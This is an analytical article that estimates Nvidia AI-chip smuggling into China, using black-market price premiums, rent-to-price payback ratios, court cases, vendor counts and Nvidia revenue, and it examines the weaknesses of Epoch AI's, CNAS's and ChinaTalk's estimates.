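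Prices of older chips rose even faster. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the price of a server with A100s went from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that the US also bars from China, went from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. Both comparisons are between a typical earlier price and a later maximum, so they probably overstate the increases somewhat.

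Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and most of the A100s on sale in China were probably already in the country before the crackdown, so the crackdown can't have removed many of them. Their price rose because customers who couldn't get newer chips bid for old ones instead. Legal supply had also failed to arrive, since Chinese customs officers blocked H200s that the US had approved for export. The price of a nearly unchanged stock of chips could therefore triple within months, which made it a very poor measure of the size of that stock.

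### Opposite price moves in November 2026

In November 2026, B300 prices moved in opposite directions inside and outside China. Chinese companies had generally been free to rent chips in foreign data centres, but on 16 November the US announced a rule restricting this. Kasanmascheff explains in *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers* that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, based on the chips' official performance ratings.

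Data centres in Asia had chips without customers. Sellers offered thousands of B300s, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). The B300's rental rate fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index by Liquid Compute, a New York start-up, cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. In China, however, one reseller said B300 rents had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November.

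A worldwide change in demand can't explain prices moving in opposite directions, so this is clearer evidence of a China-specific cause than the rise in April. That cause could be higher demand within China rather than less smuggling. Chinese companies that lose access to foreign chips will look for domestic ones, which raises prices in China even if smugglers deliver as many servers as before. Nvidia also reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries in the same month, which would reduce the supply available to smugglers. Because the two changes happened so close together, it isn't possible to tell from prices how much each contributed.

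Most of the year's increase also came before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price at $2.8 million on 9 November, a week before the announcement. The later price of 22 million yuan is about $3.1 million, or 12% more. Nvidia had already told partners to find at least 51% of their customers outside China, so some Chinese companies may have been looking for domestic chips before the rule.

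Quoted prices may not reflect actual sales, either. People familiar with the trade warned that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. If five middlemen advertise the same server, counting the listings would suggest there are five servers. Washington Post reporters in Shenzhen saw restricted workstation cards but couldn't verify that any B300 servers were available, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg. Traders there also blamed the high prices partly on uncertainty about Nvidia's leadership, which could raise prices before any shipments are lost.

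A bank loan provides a check that doesn't depend on sellers' quotes. Freedom Bunker, citing Bloomberg, reports that a Shanghai company borrowed $14 million against a rack of 72 GB300 chips, or about $194,000 per chip. Lenders usually advance less than the collateral is worth, so the loan suggests that the bank valued each chip well above the $96,000 to $150,000 that a B300 costs in an American server. It doesn't confirm the roughly $375,000 that Chinese resellers were asking.

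### Comparing rents with purchase prices

The ratio of a server's monthly rent to its purchase price can show whether customers are short of computing power in general or of new servers in particular. It is easiest to read as the number of months of rent that would recover the purchase price, before running costs. In April 2026 a B300 server cost 7 million yuan in China and rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract:

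7,000,000 ÷ 190,000 = 37 months

The highest reported rent was 190,000 yuan, so most owners would have needed longer. The table compares this with other servers, using rents from SMM and SemiAnalysis for the chips that Reuters didn't cover.

| Server with eight chips | Date | Purchase price | Monthly rent | Months to recover price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, China | April 2026 | 7 million yuan | Up to 190,000 yuan | At least 37 |
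| H200, China | September 2026 | 6 million yuan | 98,000 yuan | 61 |
| A100, China | Mid-2026 (price), October 2026 (rent) | Up to 600,000 yuan | 35,000–40,000 yuan | Up to 15–17 |
| B300, outside China | November 2025 | $500,000 | $26,600 | 19 |
| H100, outside China | March 2026 | $285,000 | $13,700 | 21 |

The last row also uses a one-year rate, so it is the closest match for contract length, but it is for an older chip. The B300 row uses Liquid Compute's index, which may include contracts of other lengths. Both rows give a payback time of about 20 months, so a new B300 server in China took nearly twice as long to pay for itself.

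The difference came almost entirely from the B300's purchase price, which was much higher for Chinese customers than for others. Their rent was not much higher, at least by one comparison. At 190,000 yuan, it was about $4.65 per chip-hour, while B300s outside China had rented for $4.55 five months earlier.

The dates when owners bought their servers help explain this. Under Feng and Stiller's cost assumptions, and with 14 kilowatts per server, a fully rented B300 server bought for 4 million yuan must rent for about $3.50 an hour to cover its full cost. One bought for 7 million yuan must rent for about $5.60. At $4.65, owners who bought in late 2025 made a good profit, while anyone who bought in April would lose money unless rents rose or the server kept a high resale value. Rents can stay low for a while because earlier buyers compete for customers, and in April many Chinese companies could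 still rent abroad.

A long payback time can result from falling rents or rising purchase prices, so an analyst has to check which price moved. In the boom of 2023 and 2024, H100 servers in China peaked at 3.2 million yuan to buy and 180,000 yuan a month to rent, a payback time of 18 months. Prices later fell to 2.5 million and 75,000 yuan, and the payback time rose to 33 months because rents had collapsed as data centres lacked customers. The B300's payback time in 2026 was similar, at 37 months, but this was because a shortage of servers had sharply raised purchase prices.

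Rents for older chips were surprisingly stable in 2026. SMM's rent for an H100 server in eastern China was about 87,000 yuan a month in September, only 16% above the low of early 2025. That is $2.13 per chip-hour, compared with $2.74 for completed H100 rentals in the wider market in October. Someone repeating the Financial Times' 2024 comparison with these figures would again have found cheaper rentals in China and might have concluded that chips were plentiful, even though there was a severe shortage of new servers.

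A Financial Times survey in mid-2026 found instead that Chinese rental rates matched or exceeded American ones. The two findings may cover different chips, regions and contracts. SMM's published rent may also have been too low, since the customer who offered up to 100,000 yuan that month found no servers. But even that offer was only about $2.50 per chip-hour.

### From the premium to the flow and the stock

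A premium is most useful for judging whether smugglers can keep up with demand. Rearranging the break-even formula for smuggling shows how many shipments a smuggler could afford to lose:

break-even share lost = 1 − (purchase price + transport and middlemen) ÷ (resale price − servicing)

With the invented costs of the difficult route, $20,000 for transport and middlemen and $40,000 for servicing, the result for a B300 server is:

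| Date | Share of shipments a smuggler could lose |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2% |
| April 2026 | 41% |
| Late November 2026, at a US price of $550,000 | 82% |
| Late November 2026, at a US price of $1.2 million | 61% |

In late 2025 the difficult route was barely profitable, so smugglers who were still operating must have had easier routes. By November a smuggler could lose more than half of their shipments and still break even. Either the risks had become enormous, including the risk of prison, which the break-even formula leaves out, or smugglers couldn't find enough servers to buy and divert. In either case, deliveries were far below what Chinese customers wanted at normal prices.

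That still doesn't show how many chips were delivered, because demand may also have grown. Higher profits attract new smugglers, so a crackdown can raise the premium sharply at first and then lose some of its effect as they find other routes.

The premium is even less directly related to the stock of chips already in China. If smuggling had stopped completely in March 2026, nearly all the chips smuggled in earlier years would still have been there in November, while the price of the next server kept rising. Most owners presumably bought their chips to use or rent out, so only the few servers on sale set the price.

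A large stock of chips can hold the premium down if its owners start selling, as they did in early 2025, or if they have enough chips and stop buying. But a low premium could also mean that there are few buyers or that smuggling is easy, and a high premium doesn't mean that the stock is small. Chinese companies might have accumulated many chips and still want more because their AI services are growing.

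A trader quoted by Hindustan Times expected the supply of B300s in China to run out within two or three months. If it does, the remaining trade will be between owners inside the country. The price will then depend on how reluctant they are to sell, and it could stay at 22 million yuan whether they hold 10,000 B300s in total or 500,000.

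## How are smuggled chips counted, and what do prices add?

Analysts count smuggled chips by starting from known cases and known sellers, then adding an allowance for undetected smuggling. The allowance largely determines the result. Epoch AI's April 2026 model starts from about 282,000 H100 equivalents in alleged cases and arrives at a median of 660,000 smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Analysts use prices mainly to convert reported dollar sales into numbers of chips. The black-market premium could also help narrow the estimate, but only if analysts knew how many chips Chinese customers would have bought at normal prices.

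Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI therefore estimates the total twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale. Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and records the resulting total.

### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion estimate starts from 12 cases involving about 157,000 chips. Two of them account for almost 90% of the compute. The Super Micro case involves 141,000 H100e, and another 111,000 H100e are linked to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported more chips than its data centres appear to contain. The other ten cases total about 30,000 H100e.

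The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the Super Micro indictment. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the company's servers ended up there, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth did. One defendant, a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026, while Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The plea makes it more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China.

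Epoch AI discounts the cases in two steps. It first gives each of the largest cases its own range for the number of smuggled chips, which for Megaspeed runs from zero to all 50,000 that seem to be missing. It then assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall, with a 90% interval of 61–94%.

Counts of smuggled chips need some discount because many smuggling attempts fail. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three people accused of ordering 750 servers for $170 million and then 500 more. Both deals collapsed, the first because of a company's compliance checks. Epoch AI leaves out attempts known to have failed, but others may succeed only in part. In Taiwan, prosecutors accuse nine people of arranging to export 130 B300 servers, of which 74 reached China.

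The table applies the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges to the alleged cases.

| Case | Alleged H100e | Share assumed to have reached China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | 75% | 105,800 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,500 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,300 |

Multiplying by 80% for accuracy leaves 153,000 H100e. Dividing that by the detection rate, which has a median of 24.5% in Epoch AI's notes, gives 624,000. The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

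### How much smuggling comes to light?

Epoch AI gives two different estimates of the detection rate. The main text gives a median of 25% with a 90% interval of 10–80%, while a footnote gives 24.5% with 10–60%. The footnote's figures are more consistent with each other if the rate follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for uncertain positive quantities. The median would then be the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, which is 24.5% for 10–60% and 28.3% for 10–80%.

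The published result fits the wider range better, however. Dividing 153,000 by 28.3% gives 541,000, close to the simulated median of 530,000. This check depends on the midpoints in the table above, so it isn't clear which range the model used. The choice matters more for the low end of the estimate than for the middle:

| Detection rate | Total H100e | Total if no Megaspeed chips reached China |
|---|---|---|
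| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,090,000 |
| 24.5% | 624,000 | 443,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 181,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 136,000 |

The estimated total falls by a factor of eight as the assumed detection rate rises from 10% to 80%. A single doubtful case also changes the total by almost 30%, because the model multiplies every alleged chip by about four.

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI draws on estimates of the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be detected at a higher rate than other illicit trade, such as drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments.

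But the detection rate for offenders may differ from the rate for chips. Suppose four large operations smuggle 100,000 chips each and 400 small ones smuggle 500 each. If investigators find half of the large operations and a tenth of the small ones, they catch about 10% of the smugglers but find about 37% of the chips. Two very large cases account for much of the alleged compute in Epoch AI's database, so the detection rate for chips may well be higher than the rate for offenders, which would make the estimated total smaller.

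Slow investigations have the opposite effect. The model needs the share of smuggling that had come to light by April 2026, not the share that will eventually come to light. A lawyer told Gerut that most export-control investigations take years. Greg Lui's arrest in October 2026, for example, concerned servers from 2023 and 2024. If they were all H100 servers at about $281,000 each, the alleged $300 million worth would add about 8,500 H100e to a database that ends well after those shipments.

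Epoch AI writes that the true total is almost certainly higher than 300,000 H100e, but if the simulated totals in its diversion estimate are roughly lognormal, about a fifth of them are below 300,000. Totals can be this low because the model discounts the allegations before scaling them up to allow for undetected smuggling. At a high detection rate, the discount is larger than that allowance.

Nvidia argues that smuggling is insignificant. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson puts diversion at less than 0.5% "in recent court cases". That figure excludes undetected smuggling. Dividing 0.5% by a detection rate of 24.5% gives 2%, not far from Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's compute. The two percentages may not use the same units, but much of the disagreement seems to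 be about smuggling outside the court cases.

### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each sells. It draws heavily on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, 25 of which it had contacted. Grunewald and Fist allow for half or double the reported number of distributors, with a 90% interval of 38 to 150. Epoch AI uses the same interval for 2024 and widens it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when journalists published less about the number of sellers.

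Sales per vendor are much less certain. Grunewald and Fist assume 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. If sales per vendor follow a lognormal distribution, the average is about 2,690 chips a year, and 75 vendors would sell about 202,000. Using the midpoint of the range on a log scale, about 1,560, would give 117,000. That total is too low because a few very large sellers raise the average above the midpoint.

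The low end of the range is close to what journalists found. Grunewald and Fist calculate from news reports that a vendor sold about 200 chips a year on average. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 a year. They assume much higher sales because reporters had also found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Those deals are a fair reason to expect some large sellers, but most of the estimated volume then comes from an assumption about how common such sellers are.

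Online listings offer a partial check. Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards on three Chinese platforms. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

If the claims are true, this supports the idea of large sellers, but according to the paper, some listings are probably fake. Several middlemen may also advertise the same servers. Stock on one date doesn't show a year's sales, since a vendor with 400 chips may sell that many every month or never sell them.

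Epoch AI's model also assumes that vendors' sales vary partly through a shared market-wide shock and partly individually. Treating each vendor's sales as independent would make the total look too certain, because the differences would mostly cancel out, while assuming that all vendors always have the same sales would make it look too uncertain. For the months when the US banned the H20, the model allows for much larger vendors, because the Financial Times had reported one that sold almost $400 million worth of chips.

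Finally, some companies may arrange their own smuggling without a vendor that journalists could find. To account for this, Epoch AI assumes that 82% of chips pass through vendors and brokers, with an interval of 57–96%, and divides by that share, which raises the 117,000 chips in the simple calculation to 143,000. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, in The Standard, reports that many large companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions, which gives them a motive to use intermediaries. For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale side gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

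### Why the combined estimate is higher and narrower

Epoch AI averages its simulated totals for diversion and resale, with somewhat more weight on diversion. If one run gives 400,000 for diversion and 1 million for resale, an equal-weight average would be 700,000, and the extra weight on diversion makes the result somewhat lower.

Averaging raises the median because both distributions have a long upper tail. Suppose each side is equally likely to give 200,000, 600,000 or 1.6 million. There are nine equally likely pairs, with these averages in thousands:

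200, 400, 400, 600, 900, 900, 1,100, 1,100, 1,600

The median has risen from 600,000 to 900,000 because one high draw pulls an average up more than one low draw pulls it down. Extreme results are also rarer. Each side has a one in three chance of giving 1.6 million, but the average is that high only when both do, which happens in one pair out of nine. For the same reasons, Epoch AI's combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure than to the diversion figure, even though diversion gets more weight, and the combined interval is narrower than either side's.

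The narrower interval is justified only if the errors on the two sides are independent. If the errors always moved together, an equal-weight average would have a median of 615,000 and an interval of 205,000 to 1.95 million, which are the averages of the published medians and endpoints. The errors are probably partly correlated. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and the $1 billion of smuggled chips that the Financial Times reported may also include some of the Super Micro servers, since the newspaper repeatedly mentioned that company's products.

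### Three estimates with shared evidence

The main published estimates look similar. The table gives medians and 90% intervals in H100e, using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS chip count.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from the CNAS paper | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
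| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The CNAS paper's median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk counts each of them as one H100e, while Epoch AI assumes that a third were weaker A100s, so the table lists the same estimate as both 140,000 and 103,000 H100e.

The low end of ChinaTalk's interval for 2024 and 2025 combined is exactly the sum of the two years' low ends, and the high end is the sum of their high ends. This assumes that both years were extreme in the same direction, so the interval is too wide unless the two years' errors are perfectly correlated. Adding the medians probably makes the middle estimate slightly too low, for the same reason that averaging raised Epoch AI's median.

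The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure directly from the CNAS paper, and Epoch AI uses that paper's assumptions about vendors. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both rely on the Financial Times' report and the Super Micro case. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of news of that case alone. If vendors sell far fewer chips than the CNAS paper assumes, all three estimates are too high.

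Epoch AI's diversion-side evidence is the most independent, since it doesn't depend on vendor sales, and it points to a possible weakness in the CNAS model. Grunewald and Fist consider a second route, in which one to ten cloud companies outside China act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40–99% of them. Typical values give around 65,000 chips, and the highest give almost a million. They assign a 75% chance to small vendors being the only major route in 2024, a 20% chance to both routes and 5% to something else. Yet the two cases that dominate Epoch AI's database resemble the front-company route. Much of that alleged smuggling happened in 2025, so it doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong for 2024, but a model for later years should probably give large front companies more weight.

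ChinaTalk reports two separate estimates of China's total compute, one based on chip supply and the other on the compute needed for Chinese AI models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk finds this agreement encouraging, but it provides little evidence about smuggling because smuggled chips are only 16% of the supply estimate. Doubling them would raise the total to about 3.3 million, well within the estimate's uncertainty.

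In November 2026 SemiAnalysis published a much higher estimate, based on its own model of chip production and destinations. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports it as more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China. SemiAnalysis did not disclose the mix of chips. If the figure refers to the rated power of the chips alone, 1.5 gigawatts is 2.1 million H200s (about 2.1 million H100e) or 1.5 million B200s (about 3.8 million H100e). If it covers whole servers, the total is closer to 1 million H100e if they contain H100s, or 1.8 million if they contain GB200s.

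The lower readings overlap with Epoch AI's interval, especially since the newer estimate may include chips smuggled in 2026, but the higher ones are far outside it. SemiAnalysis also says the US Department of Commerce reached a similar conclusion. Its estimate is valuable because it seems to use a different method, but without a count of chips nobody can tell how large the disagreement is.

### Converting dollars into chips

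Court cases and newspapers often report the value of a shipment instead of the number of chips. The conversion is simple if the price is right:

number of chips = reported sales ÷ price per chip

The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is what the Southeast Asian company paid the manufacturer, so the legal price is the right one for converting it into a number of chips. Epoch AI estimates about 80,000 chips, or $31,250 each. At the $35,000 per chip implied by one of Lui's orders, the total would be about 71,000. The mix of chips affects the estimate of computing power even more. Epoch AI assumes that half were B200s, which makes the 80,000 chips equal to 141,000 H100e. The total would be 80,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s and about 202,000 if all were B200s.

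An analyst also has to know whether a price covers a bare chip or its share of a complete server. In another alleged case, Epoch AI's table lists $250 million for about 10,000 H100s, or $25,000 each, which is close to the price of a single card. If the money paid for complete servers at $35,000 per chip, it would have bought about 7,100 chips.

Resale totals should be divided by the black-market price to estimate the number of chips. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the Financial Times' $1 billion figure came partly from sales contracts, so it probably reflects what Chinese customers paid. Epoch AI converts it into about 24,000 chips, or $41,700 each. Using the Super Micro price would give 32,000, a third too many.

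Dividing the value of black-market sales by the legal price overstates the number of chips by a factor of one plus the premium. The error was small in late 2025 but much larger a year later. The table shows the error for $1 billion of B300 server sales in China, using US prices of $500,000 per server in late 2025 and $550,000 after that.

| Date | Price per server in China | Chips sold | Chips counted at the US price | Overcount |
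|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $570,000 | 14,000 | 16,000 | 1.1 times |
| April 2026 | $1 million | 8,000 | 14,500 | 1.8 times |
| Late November 2026 | $3.1 million | 2,500 | 14,500 | 5.7 times |

At the highest price that Tom's Hardware reports for November, $3.4 million, the overcount would be by a factor of 6.2. The opposite mistake is just as serious. If prosecutors report what a front company paid a manufacturer and an analyst divides that amount by a Chinese resale price, the count would miss most of the chips.

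The right premium is uncertain even for 2024. Grunewald and Fist write that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than legal ones. But three large deals in Epoch AI's table, covering about 9,200 H100s, were worth $453 million at resale prices, or $49,000 per chip, which is 40% more than $35,000. The large deals may have included extra equipment or services, so they don't necessarily contradict the lower premiums that other traders reported.

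### Could the premium narrow the estimate?

None of the three estimates uses the premium to infer how many chips smugglers delivered. To use it this way, an analyst would treat it as a sign of how far deliveries fell short of demand. With a constant demand elasticity:

chips delivered = chips customers would buy at the legal price ÷ (1 + premium)^(demand elasticity)

In 2025 the reported premium for B200 servers was about 50%. Suppose Chinese customers would have bought between 300,000 and 1.2 million H100e of smuggled chips that year at the legal price, and that the elasticity of demand was between 0.5 and 2. Estimated deliveries then range from 133,000 H100e (300,000 ÷ 1.5²) to 980,000 H100e (1.2 million ÷ 1.5^0.5).

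This range is about as wide as Epoch AI's interval for 2025, whose high end is 6.8 times its low end. If it were a reliable 90% interval with errors independent of Epoch AI's, combining the two would reduce that ratio to about 4. A simulation could combine them by giving more weight to totals that better fit the observed premium.

The main obstacle is uncertainty about demand. The range of 300,000 to 1.2 million is invented, and the real uncertainty is probably greater, because customers could also buy Huawei chips, rent chips abroad or, for part of the year, buy H20s legally. Demand for smuggled chips changed whenever one of these alternatives became easier or harder to get. Errors in the price data also wouldn't be fully independent of errors in the evidence about vendors, since many of the prices come from the same traders and newspaper reports.

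The premium could be more useful for dividing a total between periods. Epoch AI splits its 2024 estimate between quarters according to H100 production in the previous quarter, which puts 18% of the smuggling in the first quarter and 33% in the last. A sharp rise in the premium late in the year might suggest that deliveries hadn't grown as fast as this split implies. But it could also mean that demand had grown faster than deliveries, and the price rises of 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason.

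A low premium puts some limit on how many shipments smugglers were losing. In 2024, H100 servers sold for about 25% more in China than in the US. At that premium, a smuggler with the invented costs of the moderate smuggling route ($10,000 for transport and middlemen and $25,000 for servicing) could lose at most 11% of shipments and still break even. This suggests that most shipments arrived, and an analyst could use the limit to refine the discount for chips that never reached China.

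The price premium wouldn't help estimate the detection rate, because authorities can discover a shipment years after the smuggler has been paid. That limits what the premium can add, since the detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty in the diversion estimate. Even if analysts knew exactly how accurate the reports were overall, the estimate would still range from roughly 180,000 to 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

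## Can hidden chips be found by subtracting known holdings from total sales?

Subtracting known holdings from total sales can't yet reveal hidden chips on a national or world scale. The leftover chips far outnumber any estimate of smuggling, and most of them probably belong to ordinary companies that analysts haven't listed. The errors in the calculation are also about as large as the number of smuggled chips. The method works better for a single company, where investigators can compare customs records with a count of installed chips.

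The appeal of the method is that smugglers don't make chips. Nearly every smuggled Nvidia chip had a legal first buyer, so Nvidia's revenue already includes it. If analysts knew every sale and every legitimate owner, the chips left over would be the hidden ones. In practice, the residual also contains other things:

residual = hidden chips + chips with unlisted owners + overestimate of sales − overestimate of known holdings

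### From revenue to chips

Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI chips and servers every quarter, but not how many chips it sold. Epoch AI estimates the number as follows:

1. Take Nvidia's compute revenue and remove 1–5% for software and cloud services.
2. Split the rest between chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors.
3. Divide the revenue from each model by its average price.

In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia earned $33,000 to $42,000 per B200. Dividing the revenue by the geometric mean of that range, $37,200, gives about 296,000 chips.

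The average price is hard to estimate because customers buy most Blackwells in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Nvidia counts some of that money as networking revenue. Other companies assemble many of the racks and keep the revenue from the parts they add. Epoch AI therefore uses a range below most of the rack prices.

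### How accurate is the total?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check in late 2025 when he said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October. He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted each one as two. The last column converts the differences to H100e, at 2.53 per Blackwell.

| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's figure | Difference in chips | Difference in H100e |
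|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +300,000 | +300,000 |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −460,000 | −1,160,000 |
| Total | 6.84 million | 7 million | −160,000 | −860,000 |

The model's total chip count is only 2% too low because its errors for the two generations partly cancel out. The errors don't cancel in computing power, since a Blackwell counts for much more than a Hopper. The model misses about 860,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled to China through 2025.

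The close match for Hopper is also less reassuring than it looks. Huang said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, which would mean about 5 million chips at that price. Epoch AI also raised its price assumptions for 2024 and 2025 partly because of Huang's figure, so its model was bound to come closer to that figure.

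The shortfall in Blackwells is harder to explain. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, but moving the revenue from 300,000 Hoppers to Blackwell would add only about 210,000 Blackwells. Cheaper versions of the B200 could explain some of the rest, since Epoch AI uses prices for the more expensive rack systems.

Uncertainty about prices is enough to hide a large smuggling trade. The same revenue implies 27% more chips at a price of $33,000 than at $42,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.6 million B200s could therefore range from 1.42 million to 1.81 million, a difference of about 390,000 chips. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips of all kinds to China in 2025, with a 90% interval of 110,000 to 751,000.

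The B300's price is also uncertain, ranging from $38,000 to $49,000. If both prices are off in the same direction, the estimate ranges from 2.25 million to 2.87 million Blackwells. Even the top of that range is below Nvidia's figure of 3 million, so the price ranges don't cover all the uncertainty.

### Assigning the chips to owners

To find out who owns the chips, Epoch AI uses different evidence for different kinds of owner:

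| Owner | Main evidence | Nvidia compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | Nvidia's statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending | About 60% of the total |
| CoreWeave, the largest neocloud | Its reported chip numbers and power capacity | 852,000 H100e |
| xAI | Capacity of its two main data centres | 550,000 H100e |
| Chinese companies, legal purchases | Nvidia's China revenue, mostly from chips made for that market | 400,000 H100e |
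| Other | What remains | About a quarter of the total |

Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. Analysts divide that share between companies, and Epoch AI adjusts their figures to fit later statements. For most of 2025, Epoch AI assigns the five hyperscalers considered here the following shares of data-centre revenue: Microsoft 21%, Meta about 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%.

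Hyperscalers probably pay 5–10% less than other customers, so they get more chips for their money. If they account for a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, their number of chips per dollar exceeds the average by this factor:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a 5% discount, the factor is 1.03. With a 10% discount, it is 1.06.

This small correction matters because the Hoppers and Blackwells in Epoch AI's model total about 10.7 million H100e. Raising the hyperscalers' 60% share by 6% instead of 3% moves about another 190,000 H100e out of "Other". An error of three percentage points in their share of the total would move 320,000 H100e, which is more than the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

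Errors in the estimate of total sales can have a larger effect, depending on how analysts count the known holdings. If they calculate an owner's holding as a share of the total, a 10% error in the total changes both the holding and the residual by 10%. If they count every owner's chips separately, the residual is off by the full error. Overestimating total sales of 10.7 million H100e by 10% would then add 1.07 million to the residual, raising a residual of 2.7 million by about 40%. Better evidence about owners therefore wouldn't help much without a better estimate of total sales.

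CoreWeave shows how good the evidence about one company can be. It reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI used its later capacity figures to estimate how many chips it added. As a check, Epoch AI assumed that H100s and H200s rented for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, with 80% of capacity in use. The estimated fleet would then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. But rental rates 10% higher would have raised the revenue estimate to $5.42 billion, so the match doesn't confirm the size of the fleet to within a few percent.

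Even for CoreWeave, the number of chips in storage is unclear. Epoch AI writes that the company had 79,000 chips awaiting installation at the end of 2025, but its totals of 520,000 chips owned and 497,000 installed differ by only about 23,000.

### What is in "Other"?

A quarter of 10.7 million H100e is about 2.7 million, four times the median smuggling estimate. According to Epoch AI, dozens of smaller neoclouds may own most of this remainder. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", a marketing term for projects that national governments promote but companies usually own. Many of those companies are neoclouds outside the US, so the two groups overlap. The remainder also includes Tesla, which reported the equivalent of 120,000 H100s in September 2025.

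Smuggled chips probably start out in this category, since most known smuggling routes run through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI's charts now show smuggled chips separately, but that number comes from its study of smuggling cases and vendors, not from the residual. The residual would look much the same if smugglers had moved half as many chips.

Chips can also end up in "Other" because of the delay between delivery and installation. Epoch AI bases its estimate for xAI mainly on data centres that are already running, so it can miss chips that xAI has received but not installed. Epoch AI also assumes that none of the chips Nvidia attributes to its largest customers went to China. If some did, the hyperscalers' totals include smuggled chips that subtraction can't find.

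### Unlocated chips are not necessarily concealed

Most AI chips are missing from public lists because nobody has a reason to report them. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, searched company announcements, existing lists and news for large AI computing systems. They found about 500 built between 2019 and early 2025, which they estimated covered only 10–20% of existing capacity.

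The gaps are largest for companies that build for themselves. The dataset included 43% of the H100s that Meta was reported to own, less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and none of the roughly 200,000 H100s that Amazon reportedly acquired in 2024. Pilz and colleagues note that cloud companies may gain publicity from announcing their largest systems but have little reason to describe smaller ones. Some also prefer to keep competitors from knowing what they have.

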